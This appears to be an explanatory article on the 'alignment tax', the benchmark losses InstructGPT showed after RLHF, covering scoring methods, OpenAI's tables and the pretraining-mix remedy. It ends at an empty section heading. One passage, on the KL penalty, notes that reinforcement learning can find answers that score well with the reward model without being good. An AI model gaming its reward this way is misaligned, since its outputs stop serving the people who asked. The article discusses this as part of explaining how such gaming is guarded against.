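# The alignment tax on public NLP benchmarks, from InstructGPT onward

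## What an alignment tax is and how it is measured

An alignment tax is the capability that an AI model loses when its developers train it to behave as people want. The term is used mostly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers first train these models to predict text, then to follow instructions, be truthful and avoid harm. The second stage can make a model worse at tasks it previously did well, such as answering questions about a passage or translating from French. In 2022, OpenAI reported such losses for InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of the language model GPT-3. The same year, Anthropic reported that similar training left its larger models as capable as before, or more capable. Researchers call such a gain a negative alignment tax, and Anthropic calls it a bonus.

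Comparing the two findings takes some care, because either could change with a different pair of models, set of tests, way of posing the questions or rule for scoring the answers.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. That alone does not make an assistant. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments, as a page of school exercises might. (They had picked the prompt to illustrate the problem.)

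*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some written by the contractors themselves, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers token by token.

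The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Training adjusts these numbers so that the following formula fits the rankings as well as possible:

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

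Two answers with equal scores are a coin toss. An answer that leads by 2 should win about 88% of the time.

Last came reinforcement learning. The SFT model answers customers' prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Unchecked, this goes wrong, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and training can find answers that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a charge for drifting away from the SFT model, known as a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). PPO then maximises the average of

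r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability of answer y under the model in training, π_SFT(y|x) is its probability under the SFT model, and β sets the size of the penalty. OpenAI used a β of 0.02, at which the penalty reduces the reward by only 0.09 for an answer that has become a hundred times more probable. The formula has no term for reading comprehension or translation, so the penalty protects such abilities only indirectly, by keeping the model close to the SFT model.

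The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. "Preference tuning" covers both methods.

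### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. On some benchmarks, the model only chooses among given options. HellaSwag, for example, gives the opening of a short scene and four continuations, of which one makes sense. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each continuation and marks the question correct if the right one is the most probable. This puts long options at a disadvantage, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Ouyang and colleagues corrected for length by averaging the log probability over the tokens of each option. (Their appendix gives the option with the "lowest" average as the winner, presumably a slip for the highest.) Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a different rule for their own comparison questions in *A General Language Assistant as a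 Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They divided the probability of an answer given the question by its probability without the question, and found that this made a significant difference to the scores.

Free-form tasks require the model to write its answer. They are usually scored with token F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Precision (P) is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R), often multiplied by 100. One item in DROP, a benchmark of questions that call for counting and comparing, gives the age distribution of a city and asks which group had the second most people. The reference answer is "25 to 44", which would score 100. The answer "The 25 to 44 age group had the second most people" is also correct, but it scores 50 if the scorer ignores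 articles, as scorers usually do. Three of the remaining nine words match the reference, so precision is one third and recall is 1.

Translation benchmarks commonly use BLEU, which calculates the share of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the model's translation that also occur in a human reference translation. It combines the four shares with a geometric mean and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. A good paraphrase also loses points under BLEU because its wording differs from the reference.

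The prompt also affects the score. In a zero-shot test, the model sees only the question and perhaps a line of instruction. In a few-shot test, it first sees some solved examples, such as four extra passages with their questions in OpenAI's version of DROP, or fifteen extra items for HellaSwag. The examples show what the task is and what form the answer should take, so they should help a base model more than one that already follows instructions. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, Askell and colleagues found that formatting changed accuracy much more than their alignment method did.

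Random error limits how small an alignment tax a benchmark can detect. HellaSwag as OpenAI ran it has 10,042 questions, so a score near 78% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to, has only 104 questions and a standard error of over four points. A four-point drop on that test is about four questions and could be due to chance.

### Where the term comes from

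The term "alignment tax" originally referred to something broader than test scores. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Christiano described the tax as the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is competent, calling it "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". His accompanying overview, *AI alignment landscape* (2019), separates alignment from competence and from coping with AI's effects on the world. Rohin Shah, summarising it for a newsletter, described the tax as the extra technical cost of safety.

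Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. Two years before the talk, Yudkowsky's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) had estimated a similar burden without using the word "tax". It compares a careful project with one that takes every shortcut but has the same ideas and similar computing power, and proposes that the careful one will need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. It argues mostly by analogy with examples such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA software written almost without bugs at a hundred times the usual cost per line.

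Later definitions were just as broad. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* includes developer time, extra computing power and lost performance. It describes two extremes. In one, alignment carries no tax, so nobody has a reason to skip it. In the other, alignment removes all of a system's performance and is "functionally impossible". The entry also describes Christiano's distinction between paying the tax, which depends on will and coordination among companies and governments, and reducing it, which is a technical problem.

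Askell and colleagues were among the first to measure the alignment tax, in a section headed "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". They used a prompt instead of preference tuning, and scored the same models with and without it. The prompt was about 4,600 words long and consisted of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. On two tests of writing Python code, it lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the two largest. They warned that more intensive methods might still impose a tax.

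Jan Leike, an InstructGPT author then at OpenAI, described three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a December 2022 post on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A performance tax means the aligned model does worse at something than an unaligned baseline. A development tax covers researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the months between a finished base model and a releasable one.

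Benchmarks measure only the performance part of the alignment tax, so a model could match its base model on every benchmark and still have been delayed by months. For InstructGPT, the other two parts, development cost and delay, were significant. Leike roughly guesses that developing it cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The final training runs account for little of that. Ouyang and colleagues report that the 175-billion-parameter SFT and InstructGPT models together took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Software, contractors, experiments and researchers' time presumably make up most of the rest. Leike recalls that the first pass through the pipeline took about nine months, and estimates that a pass took three months by late 2022.

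Leike would also prefer to measure the performance tax in compute. The tax is T% if the aligned model needs T% more compute at inference to regain the old performance. For example, a model that has to generate two answers to every question and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike counts a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks as having a tax of 40%, but the extra compute is 30%, since the total is 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.3 times the original. This unit translates directly into money, but it can only be used if more compute can recover the lost performance, and the published comparisons mostly report score differences instead.

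### A difference between two scores

For a stated test, prompt and scoring rule, then:

alignment tax = score of the baseline model − score of the tuned model

A positive result is a loss, and a negative result is a bonus. The formula doesn't specify the baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the result is positive or negative. For example, a model trained with both SFT and RLHF might score 62 out of 100 on a hypothetical reading test when given only the question.

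| Baseline | Baseline's score | Tuned model's score | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, question only | 60 | 62 | −2 |
| Base model, with solved examples in the prompt | 68 | 62 | +6 |
| SFT model, question only | 55 | 62 | −7 |

The same tuned model shows a small bonus, a clear tax or a large bonus, depending on the baseline. Comparing it with the base model on an identical prompt measures how all the training together changed the answers a casual user would get. But a developer's customers may have learned to prompt the base model well, and the second row, where the base model sees examples, is a better measure for them. Even that row combines the effect of training with the effect of the examples, because the tuned model didn't see them. If the tuned model rises to 65 with the same examples, the tax shrinks from 6 points to 3. Comparing the tuned model with the SFT baseline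 isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, which added 7 points here after SFT had lowered the score by 5.

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, with an SFT model and, in the human evaluations, with GPT-3 given a prefix that prompted it to follow instructions. Two of the authors each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team used reward model scores to choose the best one. The SFT baseline was trained for 16 epochs on the contractors' answers, whereas the model from which reinforcement learning started was trained on them for two, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. The gap between the SFT and RLHF scores is therefore not purely the effect of reinforcement learning.

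### Why the size of the tax matters

OpenAI's interest in the alignment tax was partly commercial and partly strategic. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, argues that developers are less likely to adopt alignment techniques if they make models worse at tasks people care about. Ouyang and colleagues extend the argument to more powerful systems. A high tax gives people a reason to use the unaligned model, and the researchers want to remove that incentive before highly capable AI arrives.

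Leike describes how market competition penalizes an alignment tax. Suppose several companies have equally capable base models and one accepts worse performance on some task for the sake of alignment. Customers who care about that task move to a competitor, and switching is easy when they only use the model through an API. Even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in such a market, unless someone enforces the same standards on every company. A company without rivals would also feel some pressure, since a weaker model is worth less to its customers. Leike's real-world example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. Leike concedes that the products differed in other ways, so the case is suggestive at best.

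The argument applies to benchmarks only as far as their questions resemble work customers want done. It is also weaker where there is no market, as in Leike's example of AI that does alignment research. If the alignment research for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise that cost to 11% of the budget, which a developer might well pay.

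## What InstructGPT measured on public benchmarks

OpenAI's figures for the alignment tax come from one table in the appendix to the InstructGPT paper, which gives the scores of twelve models on fourteen public datasets. Ouyang and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-3 at each of three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The versions were the base model, an SFT model, a model trained with PPO, and a PPO-ptx model, which also trains on some of GPT-3's original text and recovers much of the lost performance. The plain PPO models show the tax without this extra training.

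### The training data

The prompts for all three training stages came from the contractors or from customers of OpenAI's API, the service through which businesses and developers use its models. OpenAI didn't build any of the stages around benchmark questions.

| Stage | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
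| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

The customers had typed their prompts to an earlier version of InstructGPT in the Playground, a web page for trying out models. In each of the 256,000 episodes of PPO training, the model answered one prompt, so each prompt came up about eight times. In its announcement, OpenAI attributes the alignment tax to this choice of data, because training only on customers' tasks can make a model worse at academic ones.

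The SFT data resembled a benchmark more than the PPO data did. For many of the SFT prompts, contractors wrote an instruction, such as giving the sentiment of a tweet, and several queries with answers. OpenAI then turned each set into several training examples, using some of the query-answer pairs as solved examples for another query. The answers were also short, and half of those for the contractors' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

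Benchmark data did enter the process at one point, through the reward model. This model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on nine public datasets, including two reading tests from the test suite, DROP and QuAC. Ouyang and colleagues say they chose this starting point mostly for historical reasons and that others gave similar results. The same 6B reward model scored the answers of all three sizes of language model. Including the benchmark data evidently didn't prevent regressions, since PPO lowered the 175B model's scores on both DROP and QuAC.

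OpenAI also chose its final SFT models by their reward model scores and its final PPO models by human ratings of their answers, without regard to benchmarks. A developer who cared about reading comprehension might have picked different models, with a smaller tax.

### The test suite

Four of the fourteen datasets concern bias, toxicity and truthfulness. The other ten test capability, and two of those are summarization tests. These are the remaining eight:

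| Benchmark | Task | Items | Solved examples in few-shot prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Answer a question about a passage, or recognise that the passage doesn't answer it | 11,873 | 4 passages with questions | Token F1 |
| DROP | Answer a question that requires counting or comparing | 9,536 | 4 passages with questions | Token F1 |
| QuAC | Answer a series of questions about a passage | 7,306 | 2 passages with questions | Token F1 |
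| WMT 2015 | Translate a sentence from French into English | 1,500 | 15 | BLEU |
| HellaSwag | Choose the sensible continuation of a scene | 10,042 | 15 | Accuracy |
| SST | Label a snippet of a film review as positive or negative | 872 | 15 | Accuracy |
| RTE | Decide whether a conclusion follows from a passage | 277 | 15 | Accuracy |
| WSC (Winograd Schema Challenge) | Say what a pronoun refers to | 104 | 15 | Accuracy |

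*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) later used SQuAD, DROP and French-to-English translation from this list to measure the tax on an open model with 3 billion parameters.

When a model had to write its answer, OpenAI cut the answer off at the first line break and set the temperature to 0, so the model always picked the most probable next token. The cutoff helps a base model that answers correctly and then generates a new question, because the extra text isn't scored. It doesn't help a model that puts the right answer inside a long sentence, and an answer that began with a line break would count as blank.

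The "zero-shot" prompts in this suite contain more than a question. The DROP and SQuADv2 prompts begin with an instruction to answer from the passage, and the SQuADv2 prompt adds that the model should write "Not in background" if the passage doesn't contain enough information. A model that wrote "The passage doesn't say" would be right but would presumably score zero, because its answer shares no words with that phrase. The templates for SQuADv2 and QuAC also have room for earlier questions about the same passage, with their answers, so some "zero-shot" prompts on those two tests probably contained solved examples. DROP's template has room for only one question. None of the three templates includes an instruction to keep the answer short, although token F1 favors short answers.

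WSC scoring is more lenient. The model writes which noun the pronoun refers to, and the scorer checks whether the answer contains the candidate noun or the candidate noun contains the answer, so a full sentence that includes the right name loses no points.

### Scores without solved examples

The next table gives the zero-shot scores that Ouyang and colleagues report for the 175B models, with accuracies converted to percentages. The last column is the base model's score minus the PPO model's.

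| Benchmark | Base | SFT | PPO | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 20.62 |
| WMT 2015 French to English (BLEU) | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 14.76 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 14.45 |
| QuAC (F1) | 42.55 | 45.22 | 34.52 | 8.03 |
| WSC (accuracy) | 74.0 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 5.7 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 3.8 |
| SST (accuracy) | 89.8 | 90.7 | 92.0 | −2.2 |
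| RTE (accuracy) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | −14.1 |

The four largest losses are all on tests scored by comparing the wording of the model's answer with a reference. The PPO model lost about a third of the base model's score on SQuADv2, more than a third on translation and more than half on DROP. OpenAI's contractors still much preferred the PPO model to the base model.

On HellaSwag, where the model only has to choose among options, the loss was small but still amounts to about 380 questions, far more than chance would explain. Ouyang and colleagues list HellaSwag, SQuADv2, DROP and translation among the notable regressions, but not QuAC, where the loss was about eight points.

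The PPO model scored higher than the base model on two benchmarks. It got about 39 more of the 277 questions right on RTE and about 19 more of the 872 right on SST, though the SST gain could well be luck. The paper's caption to these results is therefore too strong when it says that the 175B PPO models "consistently show performance regressions".

About four fifths of the tax on DROP had already appeared in the SFT model, before any reinforcement learning. The SFT model scored 15.79, which is 11.74 points below the base model's 27.53. It also showed about a third of the total fall on SQuADv2 and about a seventh on translation. On QuAC it scored higher than the base model, and the loss appeared only in the PPO model. So neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning alone explains the tax across these benchmarks.

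These fractions are rough because PPO started from a different SFT model, whose benchmark scores Ouyang and colleagues don't report. It may have scored higher than 15.79 on DROP, in which case reinforcement learning caused more of the drop than the table suggests. That model was also trained more briefly, with 10% pretraining data mixed in, so the "plain" PPO models had seen a little pretraining text during supervised fine-tuning, though not during reinforcement learning.

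### Scores with solved examples

With solved examples in the prompt, the same 175B models scored as follows:

| Benchmark | Base | SFT | PPO | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 17.80 |
| WSC (accuracy) | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 14.4 |
| WMT 2015 French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 13.35 |
| QuAC (F1) | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | 9.38 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 7.49 |
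| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 3.2 |
| SST (accuracy) | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| RTE (accuracy) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | −9.7 |

Results change the most on DROP. Adding four solved passages to the prompt raised the SFT model's score from 15.79 to 35.85, slightly above the base model's, so it could evidently still do the task when given examples. Its training on prompts with solved examples and short answers may have helped. The PPO model gained almost 15 points from the same examples, and its alignment tax fell by about half.

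On SQuADv2 and translation, by contrast, the examples showed the model the expected format but hardly narrowed the gap. The PPO model was still 17.80 points behind on SQuADv2 and 13.35 points behind on translation.

The tax would be even larger for a developer who had been giving GPT-3 solved examples and then switched to the PPO model without examples. On SQuADv2, the score would fall 26 points, from 69.75 to 43.68.

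Ouyang and colleagues write that the regressions occur "particularly in the few-shot setting". Regressions were more frequent in that setting. Across all three model sizes, the PPO model scored below the base model in 20 of 24 few-shot comparisons and 17 of 24 zero-shot ones. But for the 175B model, the losses on SQuADv2, DROP, translation and HellaSwag, the four tests they single out, were all larger in the zero-shot setting.

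### The tax at different model sizes

The 175B model lost more than the smaller ones on all four tests scored by word overlap. Each entry below is the base model's score minus the PPO model's, first zero-shot and then few-shot.

| Benchmark | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 6.60 / 10.75 | 11.24 / 9.99 | 20.62 / 17.80 |
| DROP (F1) | 2.98 / 3.82 | 7.62 / 2.97 | 14.45 / 7.49 |
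| QuAC (F1) | 3.11 / 4.21 | 0.55 / 1.15 | 8.03 / 9.38 |
| WMT 2015 French to English (BLEU) | 10.80 / 9.72 | 9.77 / 5.53 | 14.76 / 13.35 |

Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what Anthropic reported the same year, when its larger models performed as well or better after similar training. The zero-shot figures for SQuADv2 and DROP rise steadily with size, but I wouldn't infer a general rule from them.

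The few-shot figures show no such climb, since on all four tests the 6B model lost the least.

The 175B PPO model's absolute scores are also oddly low. The 6B PPO model beat it on SQuADv2, QuAC and translation, both with and without solved examples, and even the 1.3B model beat it on SQuADv2 without solved examples (45.37 against 43.68). The base models improved with size on all of these tests. The 175B training run may have gone badly. OpenAI searched a range of learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the model, for the two smaller sizes, but tried only two for the 175B model because of the compute required. The table gives one score per model and doesn't show how much scores would vary between training runs. The fall at 175B is real for that model, but one run at each of three sizes can't establish how the tax depends on size.

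### Weak points in the table

RTE shows the largest gain, but it is poor evidence for a bonus. The 14.1-point rise is more than three standard errors, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain it. But guessing would get about half the answers right, and the 175B base model scored only 56.3% without examples, less than the 6B base model's 61.7%. At 6B, PPO raised the zero-shot score by 9.1 points and lowered the few-shot score by 9.7. Because the effect of training reversed with the prompt, we can't infer much from RTE about whether a model has become better at reasoning.

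The tax on WSC, by contrast, is based on very few questions. The zero-shot loss of 5.7 points is six questions out of 104, which could be due to chance. The few-shot loss of 15 questions is harder to attribute to chance, although the smallest PPO model did better than its base model both zero-shot and few-shot.

The summarization results are unusable because Ouyang and colleagues report the same scores on two different tests for all twelve models, to three decimal places. Someone presumably copied one row over the other, and it is impossible to tell which test the scores belong to. One test has 2,354 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the other has 2,500 Reddit posts. OpenAI scored both with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. If the scores are right for either test, the 175B PPO model scores slightly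 higher on it than the base model (22.7 against 19.6, on a scale of 100). The appendix has a similar error in its description of the news test, which lists the solved examples as pairs of French and English sentences.

An automatic score can also exaggerate a gain. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of them about popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. With six solved examples in the prompt, OpenAI's automatic judges rated 25.1% of the 175B base model's answers as both true and informative, compared with 75.2% of the PPO model's. Human raters found improvements that Ouyang and colleagues describe as small but significant. Their acknowledgements credit Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the benchmark's creators, with pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. Nobody reports a comparable human check of the losses on SQuADv2 or DROP, where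 token F1 could have overstated the tax.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because Ouyang and colleagues did not provide the code and data needed to reproduce the main results, as they state in the checklist attached to the published version. They did release samples of the models' answers on the free-form tests, so others can examine the wording. The scores also don't describe the InstructGPT models that customers used on OpenAI's API in January 2022. OpenAI notes that those were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method.

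### Benchmarks and what customers asked for

Ouyang and colleagues doubt that public language benchmarks reflect how people use their models. Their contractors sorted customers' prompts into ten categories. About 57% of the prompts asked for generation (45.6%), such as writing a story or an advertisement, or brainstorming (11.2%). Only about 18% were classification or question answering.

The PPO model lost most on tasks that were rare in its training data and that few of these customers wanted. Most of that 18% was open question answering, in which the customer supplies no text. Questions about a supplied text, the format of SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC, made up 2.6% of all prompts. Rewriting, which included translation and every other kind of revision, made up 6.6%, and at least 96% of the instructions in OpenAI's data were in English.

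Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned one copy of the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, both large collections of public language tasks. On customers' prompts, these models did better than plain GPT-3 but somewhat worse than the SFT model, which had learned from examples of what customers wanted, covering only about 13,000 prompts. The researchers offer two explanations for the gap. Benchmark designers favour tasks that a program can score, and their datasets lack the variety of real requests.

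This makes the measured tax less worrying for a business whose customers mostly want help with writing. It also means that the suite could have missed a tax on writing, since its only tests of composing a longer text are the two faulty summarization rows. Ouyang and colleagues still want their models to handle benchmark tasks, which they describe as one kind of instruction among many.

The 18% figure has its own bias. OpenAI sampled prompts that people typed into the Playground, excluded those sent by customers' finished products, and limited each customer to about 200 prompts. A company that used the API to classify a hundred thousand support messages would contribute at most about 200 prompts, so classification and question answering may have made up far more of the API's actual traffic.

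## How mixing in pretraining data reduces the loss

PPO-ptx, OpenAI's remedy for these losses, keeps training the model on GPT-3's pretraining data during reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues call this version "InstructGPT" unless they note otherwise. The method worked well when the benchmark prompts contained solved examples, but the results were much less consistent without them. On DROP without examples, the 175B model recovered only 15% of the performance it had lost.

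### The objective

PPO-ptx adds one term to the PPO objective. It maximises

average over the model's answers of [ r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)) ] + γ × average over pretraining passages of [ log π(z) ]

The first part is the reward minus the KL penalty, as in plain PPO. In the second part, z is a passage that OpenAI drew at random from GPT-3's training data, and π(z) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole passage. Its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

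log π(z) = log π(z₁) + log π(z₂|z₁) + log π(z₃|z₁, z₂) + …

A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds −0.69 to this sum, and one to which it gave probability 0.05 adds −3.00. If reinforcement learning makes the model worse at predicting news articles or French sentences, the sum falls, and training on the new term raises it again. GPT-3's pretraining maximised the same quantity, so adding this term continues that pretraining alongside reinforcement learning.

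The coefficient γ sets the strength of the pretraining term. It is 0 in plain PPO, and OpenAI chose 27.8 for PPO-ptx. Reward and log probabilities are in different units, so this value doesn't mean that the pretraining term matters 28 times as much as the reward.

### One training step

Every round of reinforcement learning begins with 512 customer prompts. The model writes an answer to each, the reward model scores the answers, and the KL penalty, with β at 0.02, reduces the scores. OpenAI split each round at random into eight minibatches of 64 answers and updated the model once per minibatch:

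1. Compute the PPO gradient. A gradient gives, for each parameter, the direction and relative size of the change that would raise the objective fastest. PPO gives no further credit once a token's probability has moved by more than 20% within the round, which limits how much one round can change the model.
2. Compute the gradient that would raise log π(z) fastest, using eight pretraining passages per answer. That makes 512 passages per minibatch if OpenAI spread them evenly.
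3. Multiply the pretraining gradient by 27.8, add it to the PPO gradient, and change the parameters according to the sum.

If the PPO gradient for a parameter is +2 and the pretraining gradient, after scaling, is −2, they cancel and the parameter doesn't change. If another parameter has no effect on predicting ordinary text, its pretraining gradient is zero and its change depends only on the reward. Training for 256,000 episodes involves 4,000 updates and about two million pretraining passages.

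InstructGPT's training used eight pretraining passages per answer as a compromise between performance and training time. With four passages and the same pretraining coefficient, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text as the run went on. Fewer passages give a noisier estimate of the gradient, and the large coefficient presumably amplifies that noise. In early experiments, using 32 passages led to better human ratings, but training took several times as long. Using eight doubled the training time compared with plain PPO. The 175B PPO-ptx run took 60 petaflop/s-days, so the pretraining mix probably accounts for about 30, less than 1% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

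OpenAI also mixed 10% pretraining data into the supervised fine-tuning that came before reinforcement learning. The team had tried 0%, 10% and 50%, and only the 10% version stood out in human ratings. But Ouyang and colleagues write that the final models didn't seem sensitive to this choice. They compared the versions by ratings of answers to customers' prompts, so the comparison can't show whether the 10% helped on benchmarks.

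### How much the models recovered

The recovered share is the part of a benchmark loss that a remedy wins back:

recovered share = (PPO-ptx score − PPO score) / (base score − PPO score)

On SQuADv2 without solved examples, the base GPT-3 model scored 64.30, the PPO model 43.68 and the PPO-ptx model 59.85. Mixing in pretraining data therefore recovered 16.17 of the 20.62 lost points, or 78%. The next table gives the same calculation for the 175B models on five benchmarks. "Tax left" is the base model's score minus the PPO-ptx model's, so a negative number means that PPO-ptx scored higher than the base model.

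| Benchmark | Zero-shot score | Tax left | Recovered share | Few-shot score | Tax left | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 59.85 | 4.45 | 78% | 69.93 | −0.18 | 101% |
| DROP (F1) | 15.23 | 12.30 | 15% | 33.34 | 1.93 | 74% |
| WMT 2015 French to English (BLEU) | 34.28 | 4.64 | 69% | 36.76 | 3.17 | 76% |
| QuAC (F1) | 41.60 | 0.95 | 88% | 46.99 | −1.61 | 117% |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 80.7 | −2.6 | 168% | 82.0 | −2.9 | 191% |

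Without examples in the prompt, the PPO-ptx model got about 260 more HellaSwag questions right than GPT-3, a difference too large to be chance. Its training on two million more passages than GPT-3 may fully explain this, since choosing the most likely continuation of a scene is close to plain text prediction. On WSC, PPO-ptx got one fewer question right than GPT-3, both with and without examples.

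The poor zero-shot result on DROP probably comes from the order of training. Most of the loss was already present in OpenAI's SFT model, which scored 15.79, and PPO-ptx ended at almost the same level. Mixing in pretraining text during reinforcement learning may limit new damage without undoing changes from supervised fine-tuning. With four solved passages in the prompt, the PPO-ptx model more than doubled its score, so it could still do much of the task.

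At the smaller sizes, solved examples made an even bigger difference:

| Recovered share | 1.3B zero-shot | 1.3B few-shot | 6B zero-shot | 6B few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 1% | 95% | −2% | 115% |
| DROP | 0% | 60% | −22% | 77% |
| WMT 2015 French to English | 55% | 62% | 53% | 65% |

Without examples in the prompt, mixing in pretraining data barely helped on SQuADv2 or DROP at 1.3B, though it raised QuAC about three points above GPT-3. At 6B it made DROP worse. The 78% on SQuADv2 at 175B is therefore the exception among the three sizes. That score may also overstate the method's benefit, because the plain 175B PPO run may have gone badly, and some of the 16 recovered points could come from a run that went better. OpenAI found PPO-ptx less sensitive to the learning rate, and in its tests at 1.3B and 6B, every plain PPO run above a certain rate diverged.

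Ouyang and colleagues conclude that they mitigated most of the performance losses. That is fair for the few-shot results, which their main text cites. But without examples in the prompt, the 175B InstructGPT still scored 45% lower than GPT-3 on DROP.

### Why a stronger KL penalty did not work

OpenAI tested a simpler remedy on the 1.3B model, raising β to strengthen the KL penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. With the pretraining term switched off and the original GPT-3 as the reference model, even β = 2, a hundred times the default, didn't fully restore performance on SQuADv2 or DROP, and reward on held-out prompts dropped sharply. Using the SFT model as the reference gave similar results.

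By contrast, a pretraining coefficient of 20 or more recovered the losses on both tests at the same model size. It also lowered the reward, but much less. These experiments presumably used prompts with solved examples, since without them the 1.3B model recovered almost nothing on either test. Some tasks were more sensitive to the coefficient than others, but 27.8 seemed to work at all three model sizes, and human ratings hardly depended on the exact coefficient.

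The KL penalty and the pretraining term apply to different text. The KL penalty covers only the model's answers to the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Those prompts were nearly all in English, and few included questions about a supplied passage. A model can stay close to its reference model on such prompts and still drift on French sentences or DROP passages. Pretraining text covers a far wider range of subjects and formats, so drift in any of them is more likely to show up as worse prediction.

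A strong KL penalty also blocks changes that the developer wants. At β = 2, the penalty subtracts 4.6 reward points from an answer that has become ten times more probable than under the reference model. A lead of only 2 points already makes an answer the clear favourite, so the penalty outweighs the reward for large improvements. The pretraining term does not directly penalise changes to the answers customers receive.

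PPO-ptx still needs the KL penalty, but for good human ratings rather than to limit benchmark losses. With pretraining data mixed in, human ratings were poor when the penalty coefficient β was 0 or 2, and best when it was around 0.01 to 0.02.

Alibaba had more success with the KL penalty on its Qwen models than OpenAI did. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes a PPO stage with a KL coefficient of 0.04 and a pretraining gradient to reduce the alignment tax. With the reward model used there, the KL penalty alone was enough to counter the tax on common-sense and reading tests, but not on code and mathematics. The penalty therefore doesn't always fail as it did for OpenAI. How far training moves a model from its starting point depends on the reward model, the prompts and the length of training, and a smaller shift leaves less lost performance to recover.

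An experiment in *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also suggests that the KL penalty isn't the main reason models keep old abilities. The researchers collected answers that a model had written during reinforcement learning and used them for supervised fine-tuning, which normally has no KL penalty. The resulting model forgot only slightly more than the one trained with reinforcement learning. If that holds generally, much of the protection comes from training on text close to what the model would write anyway.

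Mixing in pretraining data slows the loss of benchmark performance but doesn't stop it. OpenAI trained the 1.3B PPO-ptx model for 512,000 episodes, twice the usual number, with three random seeds. The model scored higher than GPT-3 on both DROP and SQuADv2 early in training but gradually fell slightly below it by the end.

OpenAI's 1.3B SFT baseline scored 12 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 with solved examples in the prompt. Those reinforcement learning runs started from a more briefly trained model, which evidently hadn't suffered that loss. So at 1.3B, reinforcement learning probably caused most of the plain PPO model's few-shot loss on SQuADv2, and the SFT baseline is misleading about which training stage caused the tax.

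### Costs and side effects

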